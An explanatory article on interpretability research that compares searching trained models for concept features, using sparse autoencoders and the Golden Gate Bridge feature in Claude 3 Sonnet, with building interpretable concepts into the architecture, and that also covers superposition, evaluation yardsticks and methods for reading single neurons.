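# Searching a trained model for concept features, compared with building concepts into its architecture

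## Neurons, features and concepts

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Developers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, and training then sets the weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns input into output. Nobody can read a concept such as "bridge" or "sarcasm" directly from these numbers.

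Researchers have two ways to get a model with parts that a person can name and adjust. They can train a model as usual and then search it for such parts, as the AI company Anthropic did in 2024 when it found a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Or they can design the architecture and training so that named or cleanly separated parts exist from the start.

### What is inside a transformer

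A neuron is one unit in a layer of the network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the incoming values are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, the neuron's weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, and the products add up to about 0.67. The function is a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so the neuron outputs 0.67. A second neuron with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 gets a total of about −3 from the same inputs and outputs zero. These outputs are called activations, and they change with the input even though the weights stay fixed once training ends.

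Most large language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer takes its input from this vector, called the residual stream, and adds its result back in. Attention layers move information between positions, and MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons) contain the neurons. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. A single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far, which all share the stream, outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one.

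The stream also lacks what the same paper calls a privileged basis. An engineer could rotate the whole stream, along with every weight matrix that touches it, and the model would behave identically. There is therefore no special reason to expect any single coordinate of the stream to mean something. There is some reason to expect concepts to line up with neurons, because the ReLU or a similar function acts on each neuron separately.

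### Concepts as directions

With two neurons, every pair of activations is a point on a plane, and a direction on that plane is a fixed mixture of the two. The same geometry extends to thousands of neurons, though it can't be drawn. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation vector is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. The standard example comes from word vectors, where subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen".

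If a concept is a direction, a researcher can measure it by projecting the activation vector onto that direction, and can strengthen it by adding more of the direction while the model runs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the weak claim that some concepts are directions from the strong claim that all are. Simple classifiers and steering experiments support the weak claim, but the strong claim is false for at least some models. The field also has no agreed definition of a feature, which makes it harder to judge whether a search has found the right ones.

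Many neurons in Claude together represent the Golden Gate Bridge. As Anthropic explained when it announced the finding, this is true of each concept, and each neuron also helps represent many concepts. Strictly speaking, the Golden Gate feature is a direction across the coordinates of the model's residual stream, rather than a combination of neurons in one layer. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), the technical paper behind the announcement, took its data from that stream at the middle of the model.

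Researchers mostly search a model's activations rather than its weights. They run a lot of text through the model, record the activations, and look for directions that recur, so the choice of text influences what they find. Sharkey and colleagues consider the reliance on activations a weakness of the field, because the weights carry out the computation and the activations are only the values that pass through the model. Some methods do analyze the weights. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a family of them that splits the trained weights into components.

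### More features than dimensions

Searching for concepts in single neurons sometimes works. Image models, for instance, contain neurons for curves. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no apparent connection. According to Elhage and colleagues, neurons that match one clean feature seem to be rare in language models.

"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) introduced the superposition hypothesis in its present form, though it credits older work on distributed representations and on compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a signal from few measurements. The hypothesis is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Some overlap is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. On a plane, for example, only two directions can be at right angles to each other, so a third must overlap with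 at least one of them.

For example, three features, "French text", "dogs" and "bridges", can share two dimensions. Each feature has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart. A feature's reading is the projection of the stored vector onto its arrow. When only "French text" is present, at strength 1, the stored vector is the French arrow, so the French reading is 1. The other two readings are each the cosine of 120 degrees, which is −0.5. These false readings are called interference. A ReLU turns both negative readings into zero, which leaves the correct values of 1 for French and 0 for dogs and bridges.

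The toy model computes x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where x lists the true strengths of the features, the columns of W are the arrows, and b is an adjustable offset, which is zero in this example. WᵀW is a three-by-three matrix with 1 on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else.

The trick breaks down when several features are active together:

| Features present | Raw readings (French, dogs, bridges) | After the ReLU |
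|---|---|---|
| French at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| French at 1, dogs at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| French at 1, dogs at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

Suppose a model represents three features as arrows of equal length, spaced 120 degrees apart in a plane, and each feature is read by measuring the activity along its arrow. When two features are active at full strength, each reading falls by half. A weak feature can't be detected next to a strong one. When all three are equally strong, the arrows cancel and every reading is zero.

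So the packing helps only if such collisions are rare, as they are when features are sparse. A sparse feature is absent from most inputs, as bridges are absent from most sentences. Suppose each of the three features is present, at strength 1, in half of all inputs, independently of the others. Then 57% of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two, and the average squared error of the triangle is about 0.56. Giving two features their own dimensions and replacing the third with a constant guess produces an error of only 0.25. If each feature instead appears in one input out of a hundred, collisions fall to about 1% of the inputs with any feature. The error of the triangle drops to 0.00015, while the error from dropping a feature is 0.0099, about 65 times as large.

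The trained toy models behaved the same way. When Elhage and colleagues gave a small network 20 features of decreasing importance and five dimensions to store them in, it kept the five most important when the features were dense. As the features became sparser, it began to store extra ones, at first in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. This required the ReLU, since a purely linear version never gained anything by storing more features than it had dimensions. Shi and colleagues show the contrast most clearly, using two features in a single dimension. A ReLU readout recovers both almost perfectly as they become sparser, while any linear readout leaves at least half the variance of each unexplained.

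Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons. In the triangle, the horizontal coordinate changes with all three features because they share only two coordinates. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. If two features each have their own coordinate in two dimensions, and both arrows are then turned by 45 degrees, each coordinate responds equally strongly to both features. The arrows are still at right angles, and turning them back would give each feature its own coordinate again. For real language models, superposition remains a conjecture, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists it among the field's core hypotheses. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" what carries over from toy models to real networks. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged the habit of studying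 learned features instead of neurons, finding that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as learned features do.

The hypothesis still affects the choice of method. If it holds, a search has to look for more directions than there are dimensions, which older techniques such as principal component analysis cannot do.

### Searching afterwards or building in

Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, call the two routes post-hoc analysis and intrinsic design. They separate them by whether the interpretable parts lie on the path of the computation, so that changing them directly changes the output. A concept bottleneck meets this test because the prediction must pass through its layer of named concepts, but a dictionary of features that researchers learn from a finished model does not, because the model runs without it.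 The distinction is not sharp, since researchers can also add a direction they have found back into a running model and change what it writes.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018; published in a journal in 2019) makes the best-known argument for building concepts into a model's architecture. It discusses decisions about bail, parole, credit and medical care, and criticizes the practice of training a second, simpler model to explain an opaque one.

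Rudin argues that such an explanation cannot be completely faithful, because it would then equal the original model and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong 10% of the time, the user cannot tell when. Even perfect agreement on predictions would not be enough, since two models can reach the same answers from different facts. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the COMPAS scores, found that it depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal record correlate with race, so COMPAS may have used only those.

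Rudin also rejects the idea that accuracy has to suffer. On data from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules about age, sex and prior offences did about as well as COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Rudin explains this result with the "Rashomon set", the collection of all models that fit a given body of data nearly equally well. If that collection is large and varied, it probably contains a model that people can understand. Finding it takes expert knowledge and hard computation, which Rudin thinks worthwhile when the stakes are high. Rudin therefore proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates a version of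 this policy that puts the burden of proof on whoever deploys the black box.

The claim about accuracy is strongest for tables of data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. It may apply less to a language model, which starts from tokens, because nobody has a list of the few variables that matter. For images, Rudin cited networks that compare parts of a picture with learned prototypes and are about as accurate as ordinary networks. However, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) reports that models with built-in interpretability typically still do worse on large and complex tasks.

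The point about faithfulness applies better here, though in a changed form. A feature dictionary rewrites the model's own activations rather than imitating its answers, and researchers can measure what it misses and test it by intervening, but it is still an approximation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a paper from the company Guide Labs, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) object that ordinary training rewards only prediction, so a model need not contain the neat parts that a search assumes. They also use the Rashomon set to argue against searching. If many equally good models differ inside, an explanation of one of them depends on which one training happened to produce.

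### Four yardsticks

Neither route wins on principle, so the comparison has to rest on measurements. Four are useful for both.

If a unit is accurately labelled "bridges", the text should be about bridges when the unit is active. Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well a feature's description fitted the text that activated it, from 0 for irrelevant to 3 for a clean match. A label can be accurate but incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a unit labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender.

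**Effect on the output.** Raising or lowering the unit should change the model's behaviour in the way the label implies. Madsen and colleagues also require the explanation to predict the size of the change in advance, to within a stated tolerance. This test is independent of the first yardstick. A classifier can detect a concept in the activations with perfect accuracy even if the model doesn't use it, and the "sports" unit could pass this test even if its label is incomplete.

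A few convincing features are weak evidence about the rest of the model. The dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token, leaving up to 35% of the variance unexplained. Explained variance can also overstate how well a dictionary captures what the model uses. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. For a built-in concept layer, the comparable measure of coverage is the share of each prediction that passes through named concepts.

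Searching for concepts happens after training and leaves the original model unchanged, but Anthropic estimated that finding a full set of features with its 2024 method would take vastly more computing power than training the model did. Building concepts in happens during training, requires labels for the training data, and may reduce the model's performance. The added parts can be small. In Guide Labs' eight-billion-parameter model, the concept module accounts for 4% of the parameters.

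## How the Golden Gate Bridge feature was found

Anthropic found the bridge feature with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the model they are studying. They don't tell the SAE which concepts to look for. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called a dictionary.

Anthropic's interpretability team settled on this method after first trying to change the architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team trained models in which very few neurons were active at once, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. The team then trained sparse autoencoders on 8 billion activation vectors from an ordinary one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. The resulting dictionaries held between 512 and 131,072 features, which were easier to interpret than the neurons.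 Nobody knew yet whether the method would work on a large commercial model.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers first record activation vectors from one layer of the finished model as it processes a large body of text. Each recorded vector x then goes into the SAE's encoder, which computes an activation for every feature in the dictionary:

f_i(x) = ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

Here w_i is a list of weights for feature i, and b_i is an offset. With the ReLU, a negative offset works as a threshold. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active features:

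x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i(x) d_i

The vector d_i is the direction of feature i in the model's activation space, and b_dec is a constant. The difference x − x̂ is the part of x that the sum does not explain.

Training adjusts the weights, directions and offsets to make this loss as small as possible, averaged over the recorded vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i(x) ‖d_i‖

The first term is the squared length of the remainder. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activation of the features and is weighted by λ. The penalty includes the factor ‖d_i‖, the length of the direction, because otherwise training could cut the penalty in half by halving every f_i and doubling every d_i, which would leave the rebuilt vector unchanged.

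The penalty is necessary because the dictionary has more features than the vector has dimensions, so the same vector can be written as a sum of features in infinitely many ways. Bricken and colleagues explain that the right sum can be recovered only if nearly all the features are inactive. They preferred the SAE to stronger methods partly because it can handle billions of examples, and partly because they worried that a stronger method could recover features the model itself can't access. An SAE is built much like an MLP layer, so the two should be about equally good at picking features out of a vector.

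To see what the loss does, suppose a model's activations have three dimensions and the dictionary has four features. All directions have length 1, the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder, every offset b_i is −0.5, b_dec is zero and λ is 1. On a word from a travel guide, the activation is x = (2, 2, 1).

| Feature | Direction | Projection of x | Feature activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.8 | 2.3 |
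| tourism | (0, 0, 1) | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| engineering | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.4 | 0 |
| French text | (0, −0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | 0 |

Two features are active, and the SAE writes the activation as

(2, 2, 1) = 2.3 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 0, 1) + (0.62, 0.16, 0.5)

The last vector is the unexplained remainder. Its squared length is 0.66, about 7% of the squared length of x, which is 9. The penalty is 2.3 + 0.5 = 2.8, so the loss is 3.46.

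The first three features could reproduce x perfectly at strengths 2.8, 1.0 and 0.4, but the penalty, and therefore the loss, would be 4.2. The two-feature version is less accurate but has a lower loss, so the faint "engineering" reading ends up in the remainder.

The penalty also makes the active features too weak. The bridge feature has a value of 2.3 where the projection is 2.8. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage and believe it significantly harms SAEs. Newer designs reduce the problem, including TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features and set the rest to zero without penalizing feature size, and gated SAEs, which determine separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Anthropic's researchers later confirmed on their publication site, Transformer Circuits Thread, that both give a clearly better trade-off between sparsity and accuracy than the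 penalized kind used for Claude 3 Sonnet.

The names in the table are there to help the reader. A real SAE produces only numbered features, which a person or another language model then names by reading the text that activates them.

### Scaling up to Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues published the Sonnet study on May 21, 2024. They took activations from the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract concepts there, after the early layers have processed the individual words. They chose the residual stream over the neurons of an MLP layer because it is smaller, so the SAE takes less compute to train, and because it can combine the parts of a feature that is spread across several earlier layers. The text they used resembled part of Sonnet's original training data and included no images and no conversations in the format people use with Claude.

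They trained three dictionaries:

| Dictionary | Features | Dead features | Features left, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

A dead feature is one that never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. The largest dictionary has 32 times as many features as the smallest, but only about 12 times as many that became active. Some dead features may just be very rarely active, but most of the largest dictionary was probably wasted. Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the waste.

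In the largest dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 features were active per token. That is less than one in 100,000, but still a long list for a person to read. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, compared this average with the usual rule of thumb of 20 to 100. The dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance. That minimum is far below the 93% in the toy example, and the dictionaries needed all those active features to reach it.

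The team chose the SAE's settings as it would for any other neural network, by measuring how the loss changed with computing power in smaller runs. The loss fell roughly along a power law, and the team used this pattern to decide how long to train the 34M dictionary. Templeton and colleagues used the loss as a stand-in for interpretability, though a low loss does not guarantee good features. They admitted that they had no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. They also found that the largest dictionary lacked features for many things Sonnet had demonstrably learned.

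### What activates the bridge feature

The label 34M/31164353 means feature number 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary. It is the most active feature on the word "Bridge" in the phrase "The Golden Gate Bridge", ahead of a feature for the word "bridge" in several languages.

To check whether the label fitted, Templeton and colleagues drew about 1,000 activations of the feature from the SAE's training data and had Claude 3 Opus grade each one on the scale from 0 to 3. A score of 1 meant that the bridge was only vaguely related to the text or came up away from the activating words. A score of 2 meant that it was loosely related to the activating words or related to the text near them. The strongest activations were almost all on references to the bridge. Weaker ones included references to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions.

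The team graded three other features, for brain science, transport infrastructure and famous tourist attractions, in the same way and got similar results. It picked all four because they were easy to interpret, so their scores are weak evidence about the average feature.

These grades measure specificity, meaning how often the concept is present when the feature is active. Measuring how often the feature is active when the concept is present is harder because it requires an unbiased collection of text about the bridge. The team made only a basic check, giving Sonnet the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, with any English in parentheses removed. In every language, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of all features.

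The feature also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. Images activate many features unrelated to their content, so the researchers removed every feature that was also active on a picture of the singer Taylor Swift. Among the rest, the bridge feature ranked first, followed by two for places and phone numbers in San Francisco. This is the best evidence that the feature represents the bridge itself rather than a string of letters, since a detector for the English name would have failed both tests.

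The feature's neighbours provide another clue. The researchers measured closeness by the angle between two directions d_i. The nearest features include those for the island of Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park at the southern end of the bridge. Features for Yosemite National Park and Lake Tahoe are further away by this measure, and those for tourist regions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Anthropic also lists features for the 1906 earthquake, the Golden State Warriors basketball team and Alfred Hitchcock's film *Vertigo*, which is set in San Francisco.

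Larger dictionaries divide this neighbourhood more finely. One San Francisco feature in the 1M dictionary corresponds to two in the 4M dictionary and eleven in the 34M one. So the size researchers choose partly determines which concepts they find, and there may be no single correct list.

### Clamping

To test whether features affect what the model writes, Templeton and colleagues clamped them, which means that they fixed a feature's activation at a chosen value while the model ran. They first split each activation vector into the SAE's reconstruction and the unexplained remainder. They then changed one feature in the reconstruction, added the remainder back and let the later layers continue from the result. For a feature k and a chosen value c, this amounts to

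x′ = x + (c − f_k(x)) d_k

Without the remainder, the model would lose everything that the dictionary does not explain, and a change in its behaviour might come from that loss. The researchers applied the edit at every token and expressed c as a multiple of the highest activation they had seen in the SAE's training data.

Suppose the highest activation of the toy bridge feature is 4. Clamping the feature to ten times this maximum sets c to 40 and turns (2, 2, 1) into about (24.6, 32.2, 1), which points almost entirely in the bridge direction. Clamping the feature to zero gives (0.62, 0.16, 1), which still has a projection of 0.5 on the bridge direction because shrinkage left that part in the remainder, and clamping doesn't change the remainder. Turning a feature off may therefore remove less of a concept than it seems to.

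When the researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its maximum and asked Sonnet about its physical form, it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". Normally it replied that it was an AI model and had no physical form. Setting a transport feature to five times its maximum made Sonnet mention a bridge where it otherwise would not have. Most experiments used values between −10 and 10 times the maximum. At around 100 times, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

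A few days after the paper came out, Anthropic put Golden Gate Claude online for 24 hours. This was a version of the model with the feature turned up. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. It wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. The programmer Simon Willison recounts in *Golden Gate Claude* that he asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Anthropic stressed that it had not told the model to play a bridge or trained it further on text about bridges.

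The experiment shows that the direction can cause the behaviour. It also confirms the label, because the researchers chose the label from text in which the feature was active, then tested it in conversations where the feature had been inactive. Some features affected behaviour in line with their labels both when raised and when lowered. When the team raised a feature for errors in computer code, Sonnet invented an error message for a correct program. When they set the same feature far below zero, Sonnet ignored a real bug and predicted the output of the corrected program.

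Clamping is weaker evidence about what the feature does in normal use, since interesting effects usually required setting features to values that never occur on ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because they changed one feature at a time, while several related features are normally active together. Their explanation is plausible, but it means that Golden Gate Claude shows the model in a state it would not reach without clamping.

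Clamping also doesn't prove that the label covers everything the feature does. A researcher who raises the bridge feature and sees bridges in the output may stop there and miss other effects. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) described the earlier experiments as qualitative and followed them with measurements of social bias. Raising a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased the model's overall bias score on a standard test. According to the *Appendix to Evaluating Feature Steering*, changing features also had "varied and sometimes unexpected effects" on bias in other categories, such as age and religion.

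The side effects can also extend beyond related topics. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues raised a feature for refusing requests, and the model refused more unsafe prompts. But as they raised the feature further, the model's scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning fell, although its answers on those tests contained no refusals. The label "refusal" described the feature's effect on unsafe prompts but did not predict the lower scores. How well such steering compares with prompting is a separate question, and later benchmarks have been less favorable to sparse autoencoders than the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration was.

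### What weak activations mean

The name "Golden Gate Bridge" describes the feature's strongest activations. Opus's scores fell as the activations became weaker, and weak activations are much more common than strong ones. One critic concluded from the study's plots that the bridge was irrelevant to the median text on which the feature was active. If so, the name is wrong for most of the text that activates the feature.

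Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations. Activation strength could reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present. The feature could stand for a wider idea of which the bridge is the central example, which would explain why it responds weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The SAE could have failed to separate two features, or overlapping directions could cause interference, as in the triangle of French, dogs and bridges. The label could also be slightly wrong. The difference matters because a researcher can discard interference as noise, but the model may be using a wider meaning.

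They answer the objection by arguing that the strongest activations affect the model's behaviour most, and that those fit the label well. The arithmetic supports them, since a feature adds f_i(x) d_i to the vector, and an activation of 0.1 moves it only a hundredth as far as an activation of 10. They also report that setting very weak activations to zero can make a feature more specific without adding much to the reconstruction error. Researchers can use such a threshold when they want to detect a concept, and with it the bridge feature would be a good detector.

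The reply is less convincing about which features matter for a given answer. Templeton and colleagues asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They set each active feature to zero, one at a time, and measured how much less likely Sonnet became to answer Sacramento, which is correct, rather than Albany. Features for California and the Los Angeles Lakers, Bryant's team, were among the five with the largest effect, but ranked only 97th and 70th by strength of activation. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. The researchers call this example somewhat cherry-picked, and it compares different features, whereas their reply compares strong and weak activations of the same feature. Still, anyone who looked only at the most active features would have missed how Sonnet reached the answer.

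Features in other SAEs also become harder to interpret at lower activations. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) notes that early studies found features most interpretable at their highest activations. It also criticizes the usual practice of grading a written description of a feature, because the score then depends on the quality of the writing as well as on the feature.

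*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026) raised a more serious challenge to the whole method of grading and steering. It compared fully trained SAEs with partly random ones, in which the encoder or decoder was fixed at random values, or the decoder was kept close to them, and only the rest was trained. A language model described 200 randomly chosen features from each SAE and tested the descriptions. The partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through features, the partly random SAEs scored 0.73, against 0.72.

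This means that a dictionary of features with sensible labels and visible effects is not, on its own, evidence that training has found the units in which the model computes. Bricken and colleagues had already left open whether models really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description. Still, the bridge feature did respond to text in six languages and to photographs, and it did change what Sonnet wrote.

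### Are features easier for people to read than neurons?

To check whether the SAE had found more than single neurons, Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the 1M dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82% of the features, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, so the SAE had not just rediscovered neurons. Opus then wrote descriptions of 100 random features and 100 random neurons and used them to predict activations on new text. Its predictions were significantly more accurate for the features. But this test relied on a language model as the judge, and Anthropic's 2023 study had relied on a single author.

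The largest direct test with people used image networks. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues recruited 481 participants for three online experiments, reported in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, published in a journal in 2026). Each participant saw nine images on the right of the screen that strongly activated one unit, and nine on the left for contrast. The participant had to pick which of two further images in the middle belonged with the group on the right. This is easy if the unit responds to one recognisable pattern, but if it responds to several unrelated things, the participant has to guess and will be right about half the time.

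One group of participants saw only neurons, and the other saw only directions from a dictionary. The researchers tested 80 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet50 and VGG16, and paired each neuron with a dictionary direction. To find that direction, they took the 300 images that most activated the neuron, split the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the one that was most often the strongest.

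The first experiment had a flaw. If all the images on the left showed monkeys, a participant could succeed by choosing the image without a monkey, and never notice the pattern on the right. In the other two experiments, the researchers therefore drew both groups of images from the same or closely related categories.

| Experiment | Network | Correct with dictionary directions | Correct with neurons |
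|---|---|---|---|
| First | ResNet50 | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| Second, matched categories | ResNet50 | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| Third, matched categories | VGG16 | 81.5% | 77.1% |

Participants did better with the dictionary's directions than with neurons in every comparison, and the gap on ResNet50 grew once the shortcut was harder to use. The directions were also easier to recognise in deeper layers, while the neurons showed no significant trend. The two kinds of unit had about the same influence on the network's decisions, so the advantage did not come from choosing directions that the network doesn't use. The gap was only four to nine percentage points, though, and participants also did far better than chance with neurons.

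The choice of unit also affected how the two networks compared. Their neurons did not differ significantly in interpretability, but ResNet50's dictionary directions were easier to interpret than the other network's. Those directions were also spread over more neurons, which Colin and colleagues take as a sign of greater superposition. If they are right, judging networks by their neurons underrates those with more superposition.

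This evidence is indirect for the Golden Gate feature. The researchers used non-negative matrix factorization instead of an SAE. This method builds each activation from directions that contain no negative numbers, which suits activations that have passed through a ReLU. They also drew the images on the right from the 150 that activated each unit most strongly, so the experiment does not address the problem of weak activations. They acknowledge that matching the categories only partly removed the shortcut.

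The result does not confirm superposition either, because each dictionary had only ten directions, far fewer than its layer has neurons. Dey (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, reports that principal components are also significantly more interpretable than neurons in the image network AlexNet, and there can never be more principal components than dimensions. Mixtures of neurons can evidently be easier to interpret than single neurons even when the dictionary is small.

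In a follow-up, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, Colin, Oliver and Serre (2026) did test people on SAE features. They showed participants what a feature responds to and asked them to predict where it would become active in a new image. Participants were consistently worse at this for models trained without labels, and for large general-purpose models, than for models trained on labelled images. The same kind of search therefore finds more readable features in some models than in others, even though nobody had trained any of them to be searched.

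## Reading single neurons

In experiments by Colin and colleagues, people recognised mixtures of neurons more easily than single neurons, but they still did far better than chance with single neurons. In 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons of language models and found them much easier to interpret than the field had assumed. If these groups are right, researchers can search a model without first training a second network on it, and the units they find are parts of the model rather than an approximation.

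Debate about this work often confuses three claims: that people can describe what a neuron does, that a neuron has only one meaning, and that researchers understand the whole model. Evidence for one does not establish the others. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars can be described accurately, but it has two meanings. Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the model could still combine them in ways that nobody can follow.

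### What a gated neuron computes

The ReLU neuron described earlier has one list of input weights. Many current language models, including the Llama and Qwen families, use a gated neuron called SwiGLU, which has two. For an input vector x, it computes

g = w_gate · x

u = w_up · x

a = SiLU(g) × u

where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g)). This function resembles a ReLU with a smooth bend. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into almost zero. The neuron's activation is a, and its contribution to the residual stream is a × w_down, where w_down is a third list of weights, the neuron's output vector.

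The value g works as a gate:

| g | u | SiLU(g) | Activation a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.3 |
| −3 | −2 | −0.14 | 0.3 |

A gated neuron's activation stays near zero when the gate is shut, but when the gate is open it can be strongly positive or negative, depending on u. So the neuron can subtract its output vector as well as add it, which a ReLU neuron cannot do.

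Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each neuron as two units, one for each sign. At high activations SiLU(g) is close to g, so a is close to g × u. The positive side then responds mainly to the sum of the two weight vectors, w_up + w_gate, and the negative side to their difference. These two directions are roughly at right angles, so the two sides can respond to unrelated things. Pooling the strongest positive and negative activations may therefore make a neuron look hard to interpret even when each side is clear on its own.

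### From activating text to a description

To read a neuron, researchers run the model on a large body of text and collect the passages that activate the neuron most. A person, or more often another language model, describes what these passages have in common, such as "mentions of Colorado". A language model given only this description then predicts where the neuron will be active in new text, and researchers compare its predictions with the real activations.

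The test on new text is essential because people can find a pattern in almost any set of passages. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this danger to a result in neuroscience. Researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" activity because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons. In AI, probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each explanation against a specific alternative, not just judge whether it sounds right.

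Researchers also can't learn much about a neuron's effect from the text that activates it. Two neurons could respond to the same passages and add completely different vectors to the residual stream, so researchers have to read the output vector too.

### Turning an output vector into words

A neuron's output vector is fixed, so it has the same direction whatever activated the neuron. Researchers translate this vector into words because the individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular meaning. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix, W_U, turns the final residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary. An older tool, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to vectors from earlier layers. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) explains why this works near the output but often fails further back, where the model does not yet use the same coordinates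 as at the end.

Anthropic's Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for the change of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream h at layer ℓ and position t would alter the final layer at that position and every later one. The result is a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They average it over all these positions and a thousand prompts:

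J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a vector's general tendency to produce a word with its particular use in that prompt. For a neuron in layer ℓ with output vector w, the product W_U J_ℓ w gives a score for each token. The neuron generally makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely, either immediately or later in the text. When the activation is negative, the scores change sign.

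Gurnee and colleagues developed the lens for whole residual-stream vectors. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done" as the model counted, although neither word was in the prompt or the answer. When they suppressed the part of the activations that the lens can read, the model still wrote fluently but did worse at more complex internal reasoning. This is evidence that the model uses the directions the lens reads.

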